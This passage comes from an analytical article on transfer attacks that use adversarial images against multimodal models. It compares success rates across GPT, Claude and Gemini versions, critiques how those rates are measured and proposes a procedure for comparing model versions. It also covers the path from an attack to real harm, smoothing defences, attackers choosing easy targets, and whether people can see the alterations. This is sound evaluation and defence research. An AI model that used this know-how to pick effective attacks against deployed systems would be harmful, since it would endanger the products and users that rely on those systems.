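| FOA-Attack, 0.5 | 75.1% → 71.2% | 70.7% → 56.8% | +10.0 |
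| FOA-Attack, 0.8 | 37.2% → 24.8% | 34.2% → 16.0% | +5.8 |

At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack lost about a third of its successes on a model that hadn't changed. The nearly equal rates on GPT-4o are therefore poor evidence that the model stayed the same. After the correction, GPT-4o looks 6 to 10 points easier to fool in every row, a difference of 2 to 3.5 standard errors.

That isn't enough to conclude that GPT-4o changed. The correction assumes that differences between the tests affect both models equally, and they may not. For example, the 20-word limit in the 2026 prompt may change Qwen's descriptions more than GPT-4o's. The software that runs an open model can also change even when the weights don't. M-Attack's 17.3% on Qwen in the MPCAttack paper may be an example. Two or three anchors from different families would make the correction more reliable.

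The judge probably scored differently too. In the original M-Attack test, the judge gave practically no scores between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' test, M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o falls from 47.8% to 38.3% between those thresholds, so nearly a tenth of the pairs score in that range. Wang and colleagues use the same scoring instructions but don't name their judge. It may be another model or another version of GPT-4o, or the shorter descriptions might lead the same judge to give different scores. If both teams had published the victims' responses, anyone could test these explanations by scoring all the responses with one judge.

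### GPT and Claude have swapped places

In the 2025 test, the GPT models were far easier to fool than the Claude models. By 2026 the newer models showed the opposite order. All rates below are for M-Attack on 1,000 pairs:

| Victim | Test | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 60.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 60.8% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2025 | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 8.9% | 1.7% |
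| Gemini 2.0 | 2025 | 44.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 23.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2026 | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude 4.7 | 2026 | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2026 | 44.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2026 | 27.9% | 5.7% |

We can see this reversal without comparing rates between the two papers, because GPT-4o was easier to fool than Claude 3.5 within the 2025 test, and Claude 4.6 was easier to fool than GPT-5.4 within the 2026 test. The differences between the tests are too small to explain the reversal. At a threshold of 0.8, the anchor lost about 35% of its successes, while the rate for GPT fell by 91% from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Over the same period, the rate for Claude rose more than fivefold.

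Other measurements agree. Jia, Qin and colleagues report 21.9% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a threshold of 0.5. Their study isn't fully independent, because Xiaojun Jia co-wrote the FOA-Attack, PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA papers. Yuan and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote those papers, found the same order.

Anchors can also help readers check whether two papers ran the same attack. Jia, Qin and colleagues write that nearly all their baselines used the same five surrogates as IAU-FOA, whereas M-Attack normally uses three. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack both ways on InternVL3-78B, an open model, and it succeeded on 43.1% of pairs with three surrogates and 66.1% with five. Jia, Qin and colleagues report 44.0%, close to the three-surrogate result. Their results for FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on this model are also within a point of those obtained with the original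 surrogates. They may therefore have run these baselines with the original surrogates. If so, their M-Attack results are more comparable with the others than their description implies.

The drop for GPT seems to have come after GPT-5. The MPCAttack paper reports a 67.6% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, up from 57.6% on GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues found only about 24% on GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have changed the vision encoder or the image processing, or trained the model on adversarial images, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

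The gap between models depends heavily on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' test, M-Attack's success rate is 21 points higher on Claude 4.6 than on GPT-5.4. For PRAF-Attack the difference is only 8 points, because it works much better than M-Attack on GPT-5.4. A ranking of providers based on one attack partly measures how well that attack's surrogates and method suit each model.

### Five models from summer 2026

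Jia, Qin and colleagues ran an additional test in August 2026 on GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IAU-FOA succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack and 41.7% for M-Attack-V2.

The team used the same 1,000 pairs as in its main test, which included earlier models from the same providers. That allows a fairly direct comparison between generations:

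| Earlier and newer victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.4% → 32.3% | 45.3% → 31.5% | 69.6% → 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 72.3% → 66.9% | 72.4% → 68.3% | 82.2% → 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5% → 55.3% | 67.3% → 71.3% | 77.6% → 81.2% |

Under all three attacks, the newer GPT and Claude models are harder to fool than their predecessors, and the newer Gemini is slightly easier to fool. The evidence is strongest for GPT, where the drops are about four to six standard errors. The Gemini increases are two standard errors or less, so chance could explain them. The judge was "GPT-4o" throughout, but the paper doesn't give its snapshot, so a change in the judge could have affected the August results.

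IAU-FOA's average fell from 75.0% on the six earlier commercial models to 66.7% on the five newer ones. Much of that drop comes from the mix of models tested. The earlier group has two models from each provider, but three of the five newer models are versions of GPT-5.6, the hardest family to attack in the test. If each provider counts equally, the newer average is 71.9%, and the drop shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.1. Tuning may explain some of the rest, because the team chose several of IAU-FOA's settings using results on the earlier six models.

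The newer models rank differently under different attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeds more often on Claude Opus 5 (66.9%) than on Gemini 3.7 Flash (55.3%), while MPCAttack and IAU-FOA succeed more often on Gemini.

### When each victim writes its own reference

Each victim model usually generates its own reference text by describing the target image. This works reasonably well for comparing attacks on one victim, but less well for comparing victims, because their references differ as well as their responses.

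Suppose the target is again two dogs asleep on a sofa. Victim A describes it as "two golden retrievers sleeping on a grey sofa", and victim B as "a cosy living room". Both describe the same adversarial image as "a living room with a lamp". The judge might give A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.8. B appears easier to fool, although both gave the same answer. An update can cause the same problem if it makes a model's descriptions shorter or vaguer.

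A fixed reference would hold every victim to the same standard. It needn't take much work, since the common targets come from MSCOCO, which provides five human captions for each image. For 1,000 pairs and six victims, the evaluator would need 6,000 extra judge scores but no new victim responses. If people had to write 1,000 new captions at two minutes each, the work would take about 33 hours.

The larger problem is that even a correct response may not match a caption written in someone else's style, which would make every model look hard to fool. This may partly explain the low targeted rates on Flickr30K.

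The victims' descriptions of the unaltered targets can measure this problem. The evaluator already has them and only needs to score them against the fixed captions, which takes another 6,000 judge scores. Consider two invented victims:

| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of unaltered targets that pass | 90% | 60% |
| Responses to adversarial images that pass | 54% | 48% |
| Second row divided by the first | 60% | 80% |

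Victim A has the higher raw success rate, but victim B is easier to fool on the targets it can describe acceptably. The last row assumes that no adversarial image succeeds on a target whose unaltered version fails. An evaluator who has results for each pair can avoid this assumption by counting only the targets that pass when unaltered.

Reporting success with both kinds of reference would be more informative than choosing one. If two victim models rank in the same order under both, their writing styles probably don't explain the difference in success. If the order changes, the evaluator should read a sample of the responses before ranking the models.

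### Are reasoning models harder to fool?

The FOA-Attack paper concludes that reasoning models are no more robust than ordinary ones, but its results for OpenAI's models don't establish this. The attack succeeded on 81.0% of 100 images against o3, a reasoning model, and on 75.1% of 1,000 images against GPT-4o. But on a set of 100 images, its success rate against GPT-4o was also 81.0%.

Whether M-Attack appears more successful against o3 or GPT-4o depends on which GPT-4o test is used. It succeeded on 67.0% of 100 images against o3, compared with 60.3% of 1,000 images and 73.0% of 100 images against GPT-4o. The comparison using 100 images for each model is probably fairer, because attacks generally did better on the smaller sets. The paper doesn't state whether both models received the same 100 images.

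The M-Attack paper has a more even comparison, with 100 images for both kinds of model and a threshold of 0.3:

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Judge score passes | Over half of the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 94% | 54% / 67% | 13% / 20% |
| Claude 3.7 / Claude 3.7 with thinking | 37% / 35% | 16% / 20% | 3% / 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 / Gemini 2.0 with thinking | 78% / 81% | 53% / 59% | 11% / 17% |

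By judge score, the three differences are −1, −2 and +3 points, so they average zero. If we treat the tests as independent, the 95% interval around that average runs from about −6 to +6 points. Reasoning seems to offer no large protection, at least under this lenient threshold, but it could still have a modest effect in either direction. GPT-4o was already at 95%, so the reasoning model in that pair could score at most 5 points higher, even if reasoning makes models easier to fool.

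The stricter keyword rates are higher for the reasoning model in all six comparisons. Reasoning might lead the model to describe more of the planted content. The model's answers might also be longer, which would give them more chances to match a keyword. None of the differences is larger than about two standard errors, and the same images probably affect several of them.

Claude 3.7 gives the cleanest comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking. o1 and o3 are different models from GPT-4o, so a difference in results could come from their vision components or training. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an evaluator could send the same images to one snapshot at several levels of reasoning effort, with the same limit on the length of the final answer. A test on 1,000 pairs would detect much smaller effects than the published ones.

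### When old images stop working

If adversarial images from 2025 fail on a model from 2026, the new model isn't necessarily robust. Outsiders can narrow down the explanation by testing three sets of images:

| Stored old images | New images, old method | New images, newer method | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Work | Work | Something affects those particular files |
| Fail | Fail | Work | The old method no longer transfers |
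| Fail | Fail | Fail | The model may be more robust, or too different from the surrogates |
| Work | Work | Work | The update made little difference |

The pattern in the first row can occur because, once researchers publish their images, a provider may train on them or block them with a filter. The files can also change, for instance when someone resaves them with JPEG compression. Otherwise, new images from the same method should work about as well as old ones. The old and new images should therefore use the same pairs at first, and fresh pairs in a further test.

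On the published results, GPT-5.4 fits the second row. In Jia, Qin and colleagues' test, M-Attack succeeds on 21.9% of pairs, MPCAttack on 39.0% and IAU-FOA on 67.2%. IAU-FOA's success rate on GPT-5.4 is about as high as M-Attack's once was on GPT-4o. But someone who tracked only M-Attack would see its success rate fall by almost two thirds between the two models, and might conclude that OpenAI had largely solved the problem.

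The 2026 studies describe newly made images. Sending the M-Attack team's stored images from 2025 to GPT-5.4 would also show whether they fail about as often as new M-Attack images.

Even if every transfer attack fails, the model may still have the same weakness. A new vision encoder could differ so much from CLIP that attacks built on current surrogates no longer transfer, while an attacker with a more similar surrogate could succeed. The provider can test this better than outsiders can, by attacking the model's own encoder directly. If those attacks also fail, that is much stronger evidence that the model is robust.

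### A procedure for comparing versions

To compare an older and a newer snapshot, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the materials.** Choose the source–target pairs, prompt, threshold and reference texts before querying anything. Save the adversarial images in a lossless format and record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does.
2. **Prepare three image sets.** Use the stored old images, new images made with the old method, and images made with a newer method under the same perturbation budget.
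3. **Choose dated snapshots.** Record the exact model name, the date, and the sampling and reasoning settings. If only an alias is available, save any version identifier that the API returns.
4. **Add frozen anchors.** Run at least two open models from different families on the same images, and keep their software fixed as well as their weights.
5. **Interleave the queries.** Send requests for all models and image sets in random order over a few days.
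6. **Store every response.** Keep refusals, empty answers and the descriptions of unaltered images too.
7. **Score everything together.** Use one judge with fixed weights for all responses, including any that survive from earlier tests.
8. **Compare the models pair by pair.** Report the results for each image set separately, next to the change on the anchors.

Interleaving the two attacks' queries keeps the comparison fair if the provider updates the system during the test. Suppose both attacks succeed 60% of the time before an update and 50% afterwards. If the evaluator tests one attack before the update and the other after it, the first appears to be 10 percentage points better. With interleaved queries and an update halfway through, both score about 55%. The timestamps also let the evaluator see when the rates changed.

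With 1,000 pairs, three image sets and two closed snapshots, the procedure takes 6,000 queries for adversarial images and 2,000 for unaltered targets. The anchors add no queries to the closed models because they run on the evaluator's own computers. The total of 8,000 is about a fifth of the roughly 40,000 queries used for the FOA-Attack paper's main table.

If the provider has retired the older snapshot, the evaluator can no longer query it but can rescore its stored responses with the new judge. The evaluator can also send the old images to the anchors to check that the images still produce the same results on them. Without stored responses, the evaluator has only the old published rate, and the judge that produced it may no longer exist. The evaluator can then use an anchor tested in both years to make a rough correction, like the one for GPT-4o above, but can't recover how the older model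 responded to each pair.

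## What a success rate says about risk in use

M-Attack's 60.3% success rate on GPT-4o is the share of altered pictures that the model described as the attacker intended. Someone who builds a product on GPT-4o needs to know how often such pictures would make the product do harm. Several steps must occur before an altered picture causes harm, and the transfer studies cover only the early ones.

### From a wrong caption to a harm

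An app might let sailors share photographs of the coast and use an MLLM to update a map of lighthouses from them. An attacker could then upload the altered lighthouse picture.

| Step | In the example | What the transfer studies measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong caption | The model describes two dogs on a sofa | Tested on many closed models |
| Wrong answer | The app asks whether the picture shows a lighthouse, and the model answers "no" | Tested on a few closed models, mostly with yes-or-no questions |
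| Wrong decision | The app deletes the lighthouse from its map | Not measured in the M-Attack, FOA-Attack, MPCAttack or SimVLA tests |
| Harm | A skipper relies on the map and runs aground | Not measured there either |

Any of these steps can fail. The model may still detect the lighthouse when the question mentions one. The app may need three photographs before it changes the map, and the skipper may see the lighthouse for himself.

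If each step required the one before it, the probabilities would multiply. Suppose 60% of altered pictures get a wrong caption, half of those lead to a wrong answer, and 30% of the wrong answers change the map. Then 9% of the attacker's pictures change the map. If the attacker uploads 20 pictures and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one changes the map is $1 - 0.91^{20}$, or 85%.

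But a wrong answer doesn't actually require a wrong caption. A model can describe a picture correctly and still get a specific question about it wrong. With $C$ for a wrong caption and $A$ for a wrong answer,

$$P(A) = P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,\big(1 - P(C)\big)$$

If the model also answers wrongly for 10% of the pictures it describes correctly, the rate of wrong answers in the example rises from 30% to 34%. So the caption rate isn't a ceiling on the rate of wrong answers. To estimate the two conditional probabilities, an evaluator has to ask for both a caption and an answer about the same altered picture.

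### Questions instead of captions

Li, Xu and colleagues used different images to test questions and captions. For questions they used MME, a set of 1,187 images with two yes-or-no questions each. They kept only the questions whose correct answer was "yes", because the others often had little to do with the image. In the untargeted test, an attack succeeded if the model answered "no" to the source image's question. In the targeted test, they asked the target image's question, and an attack presumably succeeded if the model answered "yes", though they say only that the answer must indicate "misclassification".

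These are the results for MPCAttack on all three of the paper's datasets:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, captions on the usual images | 78.4% | 88.0% | 8.2% | 78.9% |
| Targeted, captions on Flickr30K | 23.2% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| Targeted, questions on MME | 63.4% | 36.0% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| Untargeted, captions on the usual images | 98.7% | 99.2% | 66.7% | 97.6% |
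| Untargeted, captions on Flickr30K | 61.8% | 54.5% | 65.2% | 38.0% |
| Untargeted, questions on MME | 48.9% | 45.0% | 64.1% | 37.6% |

Someone choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would reach opposite conclusions from two targeted tests. GPT-5 is about 10 points easier to fool in the caption test on the usual images, but 27 points harder to fool in the question test on MME. Claude 3.5 looks far safer than Gemini 2.0 on the usual images but is slightly easier to fool on Flickr30K. Because the images, reference texts and task all vary between these tests, we can't tell from the table which matters most. These results do show that a ranking from one caption test may not hold in a different setting.

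The untargeted results on MME are also hard to interpret. MPCAttack spoils 98.7% of GPT-4o's captions but only 48.9% of its answers. A model that guessed without using the picture would be wrong half the time. The 48.9% could therefore mean that GPT-4o still recognised the source in about half the pictures, or that it recognised almost nothing and guessed.

Ren and colleagues tested a larger change of task, but only on open models. They made adversarial image–text pairs to disrupt retrieval, then used them on visual entailment, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. The SimVLA attack changed the result for 38% to 39% of pairs, and three older attacks did so for 32% to 34%. They also tested visual grounding, in which the model marks the region that a phrase refers to. Each of the four attacks moved the marked region substantially for 55% to 57% of pairs in the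 main validation set. As in the matching test, though, the replaced word may make the new answer correct.

*Answer It or Not?* (2026) distinguishes transfer across models from transfer across prompts, where one altered image has to work with many different questions. The caption test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model, but a company that deploys an MLLM usually has one model and thousands of users who each ask something different. Transfer across prompts may well matter more to that company.

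### After compression and smoothing

Real products often compress or resize images before the model receives them. Jia and colleagues tested FOA-Attack and M-Attack after JPEG compression, three kinds of smoothing, and Comdefend, a compression model designed to remove adversarial changes. The top row comes from their 100-image test without processing.

| Processing | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
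|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% | 10% | 16% |
| JPEG | 60% | 75% | 9% | 14% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 57% | 72% | 2% | 3% |
| Median smoothing | 39% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| Average smoothing | 38% | 59% | 2% | 5% |
| Comdefend | 35% | 61% | 2% | 6% |

(The paper's text claims that M-Attack drops below 10% under Comdefend on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but its table gives 35% and 37%.)

JPEG compression is a weak defence against FOA-Attack, which keeps more than nine tenths of its successes on GPT-4o. Average smoothing removes about a quarter of the successes on GPT-4o and about two thirds on Claude 3.5. But the Claude figures rest on very few successes, and five successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 11%.

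Processing the images also widens the gap between the methods. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack leads M-Attack by 8 points on unprocessed images and by 21 points after average smoothing. Testing only on unprocessed images can therefore understate a new attack's advantage under realistic conditions.

Smoothing may protect a product less than the table suggests, because FOA-Attack doesn't take the filters into account when it makes the images, and an attacker who expected them could. Smoothing also blurs legitimate users' pictures, which may matter if the product has to read small print. It does nothing to the text in attacks that alter both image and text. In Ren and colleagues' retrieval tests, JPEG compression lowered one of SimVLA's success rates only from 52.5% to 49.7%, probably because much of the effect comes from the replaced word.

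The usual test images are also small, at 224 by 224 pixels, while a 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels. An attacker can alter more pixels in the photograph, but resizing may then remove many of the changes. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### A low rate is only a lower bound

An attacker can use whichever method works best. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that researchers have tried on a model, then

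$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} \ge \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}_a$$

where the left side is the rate of the best attack that anyone could run under the same rules. Nothing in a transfer test provides an upper bound. A high rate is good evidence that the model is vulnerable in the tested setting, but a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right attack.

A success rate measured with one attack can understate the risk from a stronger one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack succeeded on 40% of images on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the paper's new attack, M-Attack-V2, succeeded on 60% and 97%. Someone who had used the 40% to estimate the risk of a product built on GPT-6 Astra would have been a third below the rate the same research group reached with M-Attack-V2.

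The success rate of even the best single attack can understate what an attacker with several methods can do. In Jia, Qin and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack each succeeded on about 45% of pairs. Together they could cover anywhere from about 45% of pairs, if both succeeded on the same ones, to about 90%, if there was no overlap. Calculating the combined rate would require the results for each pair.

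A low transfer rate is especially weak evidence that a product can resist an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the image in response to the product's behaviour, because a pure transfer test doesn't allow such adjustments.

### An average hides the easy targets

The usual test pairs each source picture with a random target, while real attackers choose their pairs. Let $p_{st}$ be the probability that an attack makes the victim report target $t$ in source picture $s$. The test estimates the average of $p_{st}$ over random pairs, but an attacker who only cares about planting target $t$ can look for the source with the highest $p_{st}$. An attacker who would accept any of several targets has even more pairs to choose from.

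Suppose a test covers 20 targets, and attacks succeed with 95% of sources for two of them and 5% for the other 18. The average success rate is 14%. If the product drives a delivery robot and one of the two easy targets is a stop sign, that average understates the risk, because attacks with that target succeed with 95% of sources.

Something like this may be true of Claude 3.5, on which MPCAttack's average targeted rate is only 8.2%. The supplement to the MPCAttack paper includes an altered image that leads six commercial models, including Claude 3.5, to describe a skier. The researchers presumably selected their examples for display, so this example doesn't show how common such images are, but an attacker would also select images that work.

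The usual test can't identify easy targets because each target typically appears with only one source. With the same 1,000 images, an evaluator could pair each of 20 targets with 50 sources and report a rate for every target. If a target's true rate were 95%, its measured rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be partly due to luck, so the evaluator should confirm it with new sources.

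### Do people notice a change of 16/255?

The visibility of the alteration matters only if somebody looks at the picture. If the lighthouse app never showed its photographs to anyone, the attacker could upload a real photograph of two dogs instead of an adversarial image. The alteration is useful when people have to see a lighthouse while the model identifies the image as something else.

Several human studies suggest that people can notice changes made at a budget of 16/255, which papers often treat as too small to see. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants judged 30 pairs of original and altered face photographs at each budget. They were right 88% of the time at 16/255 and 61% at 8/255, but did no better than guessing at 4/255. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people rate image pairs from 1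 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average was below 2 for budgets up to 8 and above 2.5 for 16 and 32, which means that more than half of the ratings at those two budgets were "visible and annoying".

How easily people notice an attack depends on more than its budget. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) tested four attacks at a budget of 16, with 100 images and 110 online workers for each attack. The workers' majority verdict on whether an image had been altered was correct for 55%, 60%, 64% and 95% of images. The attack with the 95% result had an average change at least twice as large as the others. This suggests that SSA-CWA is easier to see than M-Attack, since its average change is about twice as large under the same budget.

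These studies used images of faces or human figures and older or different attacks, so their percentages may not apply to M-Attack or FOA-Attack. Participants were also told to look for alterations, and in two of the studies they could compare the altered picture with the original. Someone scrolling through an app has neither advantage and would probably notice less. A budget of 16/255 doesn't establish whether people can detect a change when they look for it, or whether they would notice it in ordinary use.

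A direct test of whether people notice the alterations could borrow from *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which proposes a design for online visibility studies. The design screens participants for colour blindness, checks that they understand the task by having them identify the altered image in at least five pairs, and then collects ratings on a continuous scale. For transfer attacks, it would help to add unaltered pictures and ordinary low-quality JPEGs. If people also call a third of those altered, a 40% detection rate for adversarial images is much weaker evidence that people can see the attack.

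### Is the caption test still worth running?

The caption test is probably the most practical way to find out whether a new attack transfers better than an old one. Testing one attack on one model takes about 1,000 queries for the altered images, other teams can repeat the test with public images, and results are at least roughly comparable across teams. An attack is also less likely to succeed by chance than it is with a yes-or-no question.

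The weakness of a success rate is its validity, meaning whether it measures what people use it to claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is better, because of comparisons between unlike things and measurements with low validity. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce something its developers tried to prevent, but the argument applies at least as well to captions. A finding that GPT-5 described the target in 88% of cases covers one prompt, one collection of pictures and one attack. It doesn't support the broader claim about products and users that GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o, and the same attack gives the opposite ranking on MME.

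A company that deploys an MLLM can treat a high caption rate as enough reason not to let one unverified picture trigger a harmful action. Testing the product itself is still worthwhile when the rate is low, and the test can be fairly small. The company could pick the few false readings that would do the most damage, send a few hundred altered pictures through the complete product, and record the caption, answer and decision for each. It could then count how many wrong captions led to wrong answers, how many wrong answers came with a correct caption, and how often the product acted on a wrong answer.
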